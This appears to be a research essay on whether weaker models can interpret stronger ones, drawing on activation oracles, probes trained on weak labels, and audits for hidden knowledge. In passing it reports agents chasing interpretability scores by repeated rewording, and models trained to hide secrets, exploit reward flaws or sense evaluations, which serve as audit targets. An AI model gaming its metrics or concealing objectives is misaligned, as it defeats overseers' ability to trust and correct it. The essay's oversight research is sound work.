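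The same problem affects InterpAgent, the system presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For every hypothesis about a feature, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. The targets were models from the Gemma 2 family. The researchers counted how often a revised description ranked above the agent's own first attempt:

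| Interpreter | A revised description ranked first | Features tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 60 |

But there were up to four revised descriptions for each original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The revisions resemble each other, so the right baseline is probably lower, but these percentages are still much weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Individual cases are more convincing. One original description was about "technology and troubleshooting", and the revisions added that the feature responds to informal French.

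Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result with an agent they built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in late 2025 to explain features of Gemma 2 2B. The agent could test hypotheses with matched pairs of texts, look for counterexamples, and boost or suppress a feature in Gemma's activations while Gemma wrote. On 27 features, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% on a mix of detection, fuzzing and a third measure, while one-step descriptions by Haiku averaged 83.8%.

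Human experts, who could also run experiments, scored only 67.6%. For one feature, an expert identified what it causes the target to write next, but that description scored 55% on detection, while the one-step description of the input text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that many features have no clean description, which would limit the scores of every method. They also found that careful descriptions with many qualifications confused the scoring model. Either problem could explain the low scores, but the second matters more for a weak interpreter because it means a limited scorer can penalize a better answer.

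The agent also learned little from the tools that were supposed to set it apart. It rarely used the feature-boosting tool because the results didn't improve its score. On one feature, it tested four theories, then reworded its description 45 times trying to get a 2% improvement. The agents that searched for weak-to-strong training methods also pursued the score when they could.

Experiments could still help a weak interpreter in a way that these comparisons don't measure. Our small model can't follow the long program, but it can write short ones where it knows whether a statement is true. If a feature becomes active for every false statement about the short programs, the small model has reason to think that the feature represents falsehood. It would then have to assume that the feature means the same thing for programs it can't follow, which tests on easy cases can't establish. The agent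 also has to invent rival explanations, design tests that separate them, and remember the results, which a simple explainer doesn't need to do. So far, all of the published gains come from fairly strong general-purpose models studying smaller or more specialized ones.

### Reading activations directly

In the methods so far, the interpreter receives only text and numbers. Other methods put the target's activations inside the interpreter. Some do this without training, by inserting an activation into a prompt and letting the model continue, but this usually recovers little more than the general topic. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Each model they trained read its own activations.

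Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Say we want to know whether the large model regards our statement as false. We give it the program and the statement, and copy its activations on the last few tokens. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that they came from, one question mark for each token copied, and then a question such as "Is this statement true?" The question marks are only placeholders. As the oracle processes the prompt, the researchers add one of the copied activation lists to the oracle's own activations at each placeholder:

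*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own list of activations at the placeholder, *v* is the list from the target, and ‖ ‖ is a list's length as a vector. If each list had only two numbers, *h* might be (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* might be (8, 6), with length 10. The formula shrinks *v* to length 5, which makes it (4, 3), and adds it to *h* to get (7, 7). The rescaling lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, which can vary a lot in size. Pan and colleagues had replaced *h* instead of adding to it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacing it made the activations grow too much during training.

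The oracle then has to learn what the added numbers mean. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The target has received an instruction such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle sees activations from part of the conversation and answers questions about how the target is behaving.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The target reads a text from one of seven existing datasets, and the oracle answers a question about it, such as whether a review is positive or whether a statement is true.
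- **Missing text.** The oracle sees activations from up to 20 tokens in a row and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply these examples, so nobody has to label them.

Training takes fairly little compute. It adjusts a small set of added weights and took 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B. In most cases, adding more kinds of data improved the oracle's answers to questions unlike those in its training.

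The four oracles were versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, and each read either the same model or a fine-tuned version of it. This pairing is partly for convenience, because adding *v* to *h* requires both lists to have the same length. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives this as the reason an oracle's input can go straight into a copy of the target. In that study, researchers asked such a copy whether a fine-tuned version of the model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use.

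A newer method makes it even harder to use different models as the oracle and the target. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B in which each layer receives activations from the corresponding layer of the target. A smaller model would usually have fewer layers, so some of the target's layers would have no counterpart. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) mentions as a related method, use one component to turn activations into a description and another to reconstruct the activations from it.

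Oracles can report information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time from activations on a prompt that didn't include it. It also made many wrong guesses, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is.

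An interpreter of this kind needs enough capacity to learn what the target's activations mean, and enough examples with known answers to learn from. It doesn't need to follow our program itself, because the target has already done that. A weaker interpreter also faces a practical problem, because its activations differ from the target's in length and meaning.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter, a small network that converts the target's activations into artificial tokens. The interpreter reads these tokens before the question, as if they were part of the prompt, and is never given the text that the target read. In training, the adapter first learns to produce tokens from which the unchanged interpreter can reconstruct that text. Then the adapter and some weights added to the interpreter are trained together to answer questions, such as what a person's profession was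 or what the text was about.

The researchers used Qwen3-4B to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Yi 1.5 34B. They compared its answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches in the same order. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B scored 0.274, and a copy of Llama trained in the same way scored 0.286. On activations from Yi, Qwen3-4B scored 0.299. When the researchers removed the activations but kept the interpreter's added weights, it still did reasonably well on classification but not on factual questions, so the factual answers depended on the activations.

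These scores are modest, and models generally read their own activations slightly better than Qwen3-4B did. The disadvantage may be greater with less adaptation between the two models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that results were inconsistent and generally worse when a model read another model's activations instead of its own. Karvonen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model's.

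Still, a smaller interpreter takes less compute to train. On Gemma 3 12B's activations, one pass through each training stage took about 14 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter interpreter, compared with about 34 when the interpreter was a copy of the 12B model. The adapter works for only one layer of one target model, so a new target requires more training, although the interpreter's other weights can stay unchanged.

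### How much of this evidence concerns a weaker interpreter?

Very little of it does. The table lists who interpreted what. "Stronger" and "weaker" here are rough judgements based mostly on size.

| Study | Interpreter | Target | Interpreter compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | Much stronger |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Stronger |
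| Chen (scoring only) | Mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-2 small | Much stronger |
| MAIA, as described by Atkinson and Feucht | GPT-4V | Image models | More general |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-OSS-20B | Stronger |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 8B as simulator | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B | Stronger, except that one target equals the simulator |
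| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 2 models | Stronger |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 2 2B | Stronger |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | The same model or a fine-tuned version | Equal |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | A copy of the base model | A fine-tuned version | Equal |
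| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-4B in the main comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Yi 1.5 34B | Smaller, except for Gemma 3 4B |

Paulo and colleagues describe the general approach as using a larger model to explain a smaller one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is the only study in the table with a clearly smaller interpreter, and even there the size gap may exaggerate the difference in ability. Its interpreter, Qwen3-4B, is from 2025, while the targets Llama 3.1 and Yi 1.5 are from 2024, and newer models often match older ones that are several times larger. Gemma 3 12B is also from 2025, so it is probably the best example of a stronger target. Qwen3-4B scored 0.269 on Gemma's activations, about the same as on Llama's.

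A bigger limitation is that the questions were about the content of texts at most 64 tokens long, so Qwen3-4B could presumably have answered most of them by reading the text itself. Its success shows that a smaller model can learn to read a larger model's activations, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but not that it can report something it couldn't have worked out without them. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment was a better test of that because the secret words appeared nowhere in the text, but its interpreter was as large as the target. To find out whether our large model regards the statement as false, a smaller interpreter would have to report information that isn't in the text, and none of these studies has tested that.

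## How does each setup draw out what the stronger model knows?

Both setups are meant to draw out something the stronger model already knows, such as whether our program deletes a file outside its own folder. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its answers are false. The hard part is finding patterns that still track the truth on questions whose answers nobody can check. Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong supervision as a way to study the same problem experimentally.

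### Who does the inferring?

In weak-to-strong supervision, the stronger model, called the student, draws out its own knowledge. The supervisor affects the outcome only through its training labels and plays no part when the student later judges a statement. If the student already represents whether a statement is true, a small adjustment that turns this representation into an answer will fit most of the labels. Fitting the wrong labels too would take a larger adjustment, because the student would also have to represent when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although the larger students had more capacity to copy them.

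An interpreter that describes the target in its own words gets no such help, because the frozen target can't correct a mistaken report. This is the main structural difference between the setups, and it seems to imply that a stronger model can correct a weaker one only if the stronger model is the one being trained.

A probe trained on weak labels can be more accurate than those labels, even though the stronger model stays frozen, as it does in interpretation. Improving on weak labels therefore doesn't always require changing the stronger model's weights.

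### A probe trained on weak labels

The clearest case is an image experiment by Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The stronger models were two networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. The researchers froze both networks, trained a linear probe on each one's activations for 40,000 images, and tested the probes on another 10,000. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time.

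| Frozen network | Probe trained on correct labels | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

The second network's probe gained 64.2 − 56.6 = 7.6 points over AlexNet, out of a possible 74.9 − 56.6 = 18.3, which gives the PGR of 41.5%. This PGR is lower than the first network's, even though the probe is more accurate, because the ceiling is much higher.

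The improvement must come from how the DINO networks arrange images in their activation space, since AlexNet had no further role after labeling the images and training didn't change the DINO networks. Suppose AlexNet calls a third of all huskies wolves because of odd lighting or cropping that leaves little trace in DINO's activations. The mislabeled huskies then lie scattered among the correctly labeled ones. A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries, so it can't separate out the scattered mistakes. It follows the majority and labels all of these images huskies. But if AlexNet mislabels huskies in snow, and DINO's activations also represent snow, the probe can combine the husky and snow features and reproduce the mistake.

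Burns and colleagues ran this experiment because their language models had probably seen questions similar to the test questions during pretraining, which might have made the models' knowledge unusually easy to elicit. The DINO networks had never seen a classification label, so the experiment shows that weak labels can also bring out knowledge that a model has acquired only indirectly.

This result also bears on interpretation, although the researchers don't discuss it in those terms. The probe reads the activations of a frozen stronger model, and training it on labels from a much weaker model was enough to make it more accurate than the weaker model. So the stronger model doesn't have to be the learner. It can be enough to train a simple probe on many weak labels to read the answer from the stronger model's activations.

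Another experiment shows that a student's improvement over its supervisor depends on the student being unable to express the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues took activations from a medium-sized language model reading science questions. They trained supervisor probes on only some of the activations and student probes on all of them, so a student could represent everything that its supervisor could. The students barely improved on their supervisors, but they did much better when trained on equally accurate labels whose errors were random.

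### Why some errors disappear

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a formula. They treat each model as a fixed set of features with a linear function on top, so their student is mathematically a probe. Let *y* be the list of correct answers for *n* training examples. The operation *P*_w keeps the part of *y* that the supervisor's main features can fit, so (*I* − *P*_w)*y* is the part that the supervisor misses. *P*ₛ then keeps whatever part of this the student's main features *can* fit. Under fairly general assumptions, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling is approximately

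‖*P*ₛ(*I* − *P*_w)*y*‖² / *n*

The smaller this quantity, the closer the student comes to its ceiling, because weak labels get exactly those things wrong that only the stronger model can represent, and the student can learn the wrong version. When the labels are correct, being able to represent these things is an advantage.

The same paper illustrates this with a toy example. The correct answer *y* is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, a mixture of *y* and unrelated noise *z*, and 60% of the feature's variance comes from *y*. The supervisor's best prediction is about 0.6*y* + 0.49*z*. Its error is 0.4*y* − 0.49*z*, and the average square of that is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

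The student has a feature for *y* but none for *z*. When it learns from the supervisor's predictions, it can reproduce 0.6*y* but not the noise, so its error is 0.4*y* and its average squared error is 0.16. It still underestimates every answer by 40%, because it can reproduce that part of the supervisor's error using its feature for *y*. If it also had a feature for *z*, it would copy the supervisor exactly and have the same average squared error of 0.40.

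An earlier result by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relates the gain to how much the student and supervisor disagree:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. In the toy example, the two differ by 0.49*z*, so the misfit is 0.24, and 0.40 − 0.24 is again 0.16. The result assumes squared error and a student that can represent the correct answer. Without the second assumption, a student might disagree with its supervisor just because its own features are poor. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the relationship to classification, which covers the yes-or-no questions that most experiments use.

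These results mostly concern what the supervisor can't represent. A capable supervisor can also make mistakes because it learned from a few noisy labels. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, with the analogy of a supervisor that recognizes a car's make by its overall design and a student that recognizes it by its logo. The supervisor's mistakes on unusual designs have almost nothing to do with logos, so they look like random noise to the student and mostly average out.

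In their model, suppose the supervisor's relevant features span 100 dimensions and the student's span 50, with an overlap of 20, and the student gets 5,000 weak labels. The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the 20 shared dimensions, but only 50/5,000, or 1%, of it in the other 80. Its total noise is 20 + 0.8 = 20.8, compared with the supervisor's 100. With the largest possible overlap, 50 dimensions, the student would inherit 50 + 0.5 = 50.5.

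Xue and colleagues tested whether their quantity predicts results in real models. They used a version that doesn't require the correct answers, because it measures the largest effect that *P*ₛ(*I* − *P*_w) could have on any set of answers. In one experiment, 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one, and in another, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in both, even though the second experiment fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B, which the theory doesn't cover. Among the smaller supervisors, it predicted the student's error much better than the supervisor's size did.

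This is reasonably good evidence that differences in representation matter in practice, although computing the measure requires choices that the theory doesn't settle, such as which activations count as the main features. For interpretation, the theory applies most directly to probes, which are exactly what it describes. It doesn't cover an interpreter that looks at a feature and writes a description.

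### How easily can one find the knowledge?

A simple method may fail to find something a model knows. Burns and colleagues expect weak labels to work best when the concept is "salient" to the strong model, which roughly means that it is prominent in the model's representations and therefore easy to elicit. They list finding a good definition of salience as an open problem. In practice, they look at whether a linear probe can find the concept, whether a simple prompt can elicit it, and whether training can bring it out without changing the model much.

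In our example, suppose the truth of a statement about a program strongly affects the large model's activations. Then even fairly inaccurate labels might be enough to identify the direction that represents truth. But if the information is spread over many small effects, the same labels could lead to a more prominent feature instead, such as whether the program's comments sound reassuring. The weak labels don't have to be very accurate, as long as they match the right concept better than they match any other concept that is just as easy to find.

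Probes give one measure of this. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared several ways of getting answers from the strong model:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows suggests that a linear probe misses some of what the model can do. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe closed six of those ten points. So the flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, and a probe recovered those answers more accurately than the fine-tuned model's own outputs did. This method isn't usable yet because the final probe needs correct labels. The researchers suggest that one could make a concept easier to read in this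 way and then look for it with probes that need only weak labels.

They also trained probes on weak labels in language models and saw the same general trends as with fine-tuning, at lower accuracy. Because probes were much faster to train, the team used them to try out ideas, and the confidence loss first showed promise in these experiments. EleutherAI later tried to improve weak labels with probes on the student but found no consistent gains over ordinary training.

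The table suggests that a weak interpreter can miss some of what an unmodified target knows if it only reads the target linearly. The 72% figure may be too pessimistic, since these probes only read the final layer. The interpreter could also use its own weak labels to fine-tune a copy of the target and examine the copy, but it would have to make sure that whatever it found there was also true of the original.

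Prompting is another way to use a frozen model, and it leaves the inference to the model. Burns and colleagues tried it on seven language tasks, with either no examples or five examples in the prompt. Most models did poorly, but with five correctly labeled examples, the largest ones often came close to fine-tuning. Accuracy fell when the five examples had weak labels, but the largest models still did about as well as, or better than, models fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both. These results may overstate how well prompting works, since the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining.

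Prompting can protect a model from its supervisor's mistakes. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of getting GPT-3.5 to answer questions in the style of a pirate, using examples from Falcon 7B, a weaker model that got the style right but some of the facts wrong. For instance, Falcon answered that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but could no longer come up with words that rhyme with "instruct", which it had done easily before. When given the pirate examples in its prompt instead, the original GPT-3.5 copied the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

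Somerstep and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a student trained directly on biased weak labels keeps some of that bias. Their student can represent everything the supervisor can, including its bias, as if the student in the toy example had a feature for *z*. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the more hopeful theories. They prove that relabeling by prompting avoids the problem under their assumptions, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* showed that some error remains under different assumptions.

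### Training on easy cases and reading the hard ones

Prompting only helps if the model's answers reflect what it knows. Mallen and colleagues tested probes on models whose answers don't always reflect what they know. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. Each of the resulting 96 "quirky" models answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

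The researchers counted the easiest quarter of the questions as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For addition problems, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, with correct labels, and tested them on Bob's hard questions. Similarly, our small model could check statements about short programs, use them to train a probe, and apply the probe to long programs that it can't follow.

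The probes' scores are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test didn't separate easy questions from hard ones, the best method recovered 89%. So the models represented the correct answers while giving wrong ones, and a probe could extract those answers without being trained on any hard questions or any of Bob's.

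The choice of layer mattered a lot. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting the model's upcoming answer. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the training data doesn't determine which one a probe learns. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where the probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer.

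They also tried probes that learn without labels. One kind looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as it should if it represents truth. This probe did worse when hard questions were added to its training, which is possible because nobody has to know the answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything. For another label-free method, the figure fell from 54% to 36%. Both kinds of probe were useful in that they rarely learned to follow Bob's answers.

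These results are encouraging for weak interpreters, and the recovered share also rose with the underlying model's ability. But the labels were correct, whereas a weak interpreter may get some of its easy cases wrong. In the DINO experiment some labels were wrong, but they weren't limited to easy images, so neither experiment tested labels that were both limited to easy cases and sometimes wrong. Fine-tuning on correct answers for Alice may also have made the truth unusually salient, just as fine-tuning on weak labels made correct answers easier to read in the earlier experiments.

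What a model learns from easy cases doesn't always carry over to hard ones, either. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Although that experiment trained whole models rather than probes, it is a reason to test generalization from easy to hard cases in each new domain.

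### Which interpretation methods resemble the probe?

A probe is protected from errors in its labels because it combines many small judgements by the weaker party, and a rule as simple as a probe can't reproduce all of the mistakes in them. Other interpretation methods have this protection to different degrees. No experiment has compared them in this respect, so the assessment in the table is based on how they work.

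| Method | What the weaker party contributes | Can the target's activations correct its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on weak labels | Many labels | Yes, if the activations don't let the probe express the mistakes |
| Probe trained without labels | Which end of the direction means "true" | It has few chances to make any, but the probe may find the wrong concept |
| Model trained to read activations | Its own language ability, and perhaps the training answers | Possibly, during training |
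| Description of a feature from examples | One interpretation of what the examples share | No |
| Agent that runs experiments | Hypotheses and tests | Yes, when a test result contradicts the hypothesis |

Unlike a probe, a description of a feature rests on a single judgement. If our small model describes a false-statement feature as one about file operations, there are no other judgements to offset the mistake. Showing it more examples doesn't necessarily help, because it misses the same property in each of them.

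Agents can correct some of these mistakes by testing their descriptions. If the agent writes a true statement about file operations and the feature stays inactive, the description must be wrong. Here the target's activations do show that the weaker party is wrong, but unlike with a probe, the agent has to think of the right test and draw the right conclusion from the result.

It is less clear how weak labels would affect models that read activations, because researchers have so far mostly trained these models on examples with known answers. Like probes, they learn from many examples, so they might ignore some wrong answers in their training data. But they are far more flexible than a linear probe, which makes it easier for them to learn any pattern in the mistakes. They can also give the answer they would have guessed without the activations.

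The most promising role for a weak interpreter may therefore be to build probes rather than interpret features itself. Our small model could train a probe on statements about short programs, then report the probe's output for a statement about the long one, even if the small model would have judged that statement differently. This would make interpretation much more like supervision, because the result would depend on how the large model processes the program.

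The small model would still have to decide what the probe measures. If all its short programs have honest comments, "this statement is true" and "the comments support this statement" give the same labels, and the probe could learn either one. The small model can separate them by adding short programs with misleading comments, but only if it realizes that comments can mislead.

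## What does access to the internals add for a weaker interpreter?

To train a probe on the large model, our small model needs the large model's activations. Weak-to-strong supervision also changes the stronger model's internals, because training updates its weights. But the supervisor only supplies labels and never inspects the weights. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the labels, so nobody has to know what any of them do.

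Access to the internals helps a weaker interpreter only if the activations contain something it couldn't learn by questioning the target, and if it can extract that information. Suppose we gave the small model a printout of all the large model's activations on the long program. The small model would have complete white-box access, but it would be no closer to determining whether the large model regards our statement as false.

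An interpreter can extract information and then fail to report it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, whether another model was telling its user what the user wanted to hear. The oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But it leaned less strongly toward "No" when the correct answer was "Yes". Ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted a good deal of information that its answers didn't show.

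### Does the interpreter have to resemble the target?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can explain them, an advantage the paper calls privileged access. The main target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the interpreters were a copy of the target and several other models. Each interpreter received the direction *v* of one of the target's features in place of a word in its prompt, and learned to produce Neuronpedia's description of that feature.

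A direction in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but Llama 3.1 70B works with lists of 8,192. To let the larger model read the smaller one, the researchers multiplied *v* by a matrix Π, called a projection, which turns the shorter list into a longer one:

*v′* = Π*v*

The two models may also use different directions for the same concept, which is harder to correct than a difference in the number of entries in their vectors. For example, the target might represent legal terms as (1, 0) and the interpreter might represent them as (0, 1, 0). A good projection turns (1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). A random one might turn it into (0.3, −0.8, 0.5), which doesn't correspond to any particular concept in the interpreter.

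Li and colleagues tried two ways of obtaining Π for the 70B model. In one, they started from random numbers and trained Π together with the interpreter. In the other, they first ran both models on the same web text and adjusted Π to minimize

‖*h*_interpreter − Π*h*_target‖

so that the target's activations, once projected, landed close to the interpreter's own. Training then continued as before.

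The table shows results from two of their tests. In the feature test, another language model compared each new description with the one on Neuronpedia. The test on full activations was harder because the interpreters had trained only on single features. Its score is the correlation with a simulator's predictions, as in the work on describing neurons, multiplied by 100.

| Interpreter of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Full activations |
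|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The two 70B rows are the most informative because they use the same interpreter and target. Starting from an aligned projection added ten points on features and nearly tripled the score on full activations. Even then, the 70B model did worse on full activations than copying the description of the nearest known feature. So a much more capable interpreter gained little from its ability when it couldn't easily read the target's activations.

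An interpreter seems to benefit from being similar to the target even if it isn't the same model, because Llama 3 8B did as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues also measured how similar each model's activations were to the target's and found that more similar models generally gave better descriptions, though they compared only a handful of models. Small differences in the feature scores don't mean much either. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed only slightly more than a quarter of the failures to the interpreter and over 40% to poor reference descriptions.

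A dissimilar interpreter also needs more training examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35%.

Every interpreter in the table is about as large as the target or larger, so these results don't test a weaker interpreter. They show that ability doesn't make up for a mismatch in activations, but leave open whether a good match would make up for a lack of ability. The closest test is in an appendix, where the slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B described features of Gemma 2 9B. It scored 34.5, compared with 43.5 for Gemma itself, 57.1 for a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, and about 33 for copying the nearest description. But the two models are nearly the same size and come from different families, so dissimilarity could explain the whole gap between Llama and Gemma.

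The obvious missing experiment is to have Llama 3.1 8B interpret the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. The projection would have to shrink 8,192 numbers to 4,096, which would lose some information. The alignment described above could also lose the wrong information, because a projection chosen to match the small model's own activations will tend to keep what both models represent and drop what only the large one represents, such as the fact that our statement is false. Later training might recover some of this. I infer this from the method and don't know of an experiment that checks it.

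### How much comes from the activation itself?

A second experiment by Li and colleagues tests how much an interpreter learns from an activation beyond what it can work out without one. They gave the target the start of a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers. Then they replaced some of the target's activations with those from a parallel sentence about Rome, which sometimes changed the answer from France to Italy. The interpreter had to predict the result from the original text, the location of the replacement and the inserted activation. The table shows how often it got the whole prediction right.

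| Interpreter | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The target itself, trained without the inserted activation | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, with the activation | 54.1% | 41.7% |

The inserted activation added only about four points. In both columns, the target's own copy did better without the activation than the other model did with it. The copy presumably has an advantage because it processes the sentence in much the same way as the target, so its own behaviour partly predicts the target's.

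Another task in the same paper supports this explanation. The interpreter was given a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicted how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed. Without access to activations, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's correctly 58.1% of the time. A weaker interpreter can't rely on this advantage because, by definition, it can't do everything the target does, so it needs the activations more than a copy of the target would. It is probably also worse at reading them.

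### Do auditors succeed more often with internals?

Researchers test whether investigators learn more about a model by looking inside it. They plant a secret in the model and compare investigators who have different tools.

Besides the secret word, Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of secret, the user's gender and an instruction that reaches the target in encoded form. The oracles beat the earlier white-box methods on all three. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

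The comparison with black-box methods is closer. The best of these made the target continue a message, supposedly from the user, that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on the word and the user's gender, but black-box prompting did better on the encoded instruction, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work. So a method can be the best white-box option and still not justify the extra effort. In a similar experiment, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as anecdotal, an oracle could detect that a model was making things up, but simply prompting a model also worked well.

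They also gave an oracle's answers to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the general topic but not noticing that the model had learned to give bad advice. It did slightly better than with black-box questioning. In the earlier study of traces left by narrow fine-tuning, access to internals gave a similar agent a clear advantage. The fine-tuning data in the newer test also included ordinary conversations, which makes those traces harder to read and may explain the smaller gain.

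The interpreter's performance also depends on which activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. Given only the activation from the last token, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10 and beat a baseline in which Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text. With about 20 tokens, it matched the baseline.

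### Four teams and 56 models

In the best-known audit of this kind, in 2025, researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Comparing the teams by the access they had can't show what internals contributed, because there were only four teams, they consisted of different people, and no team could repeat the audit once it knew the answer.

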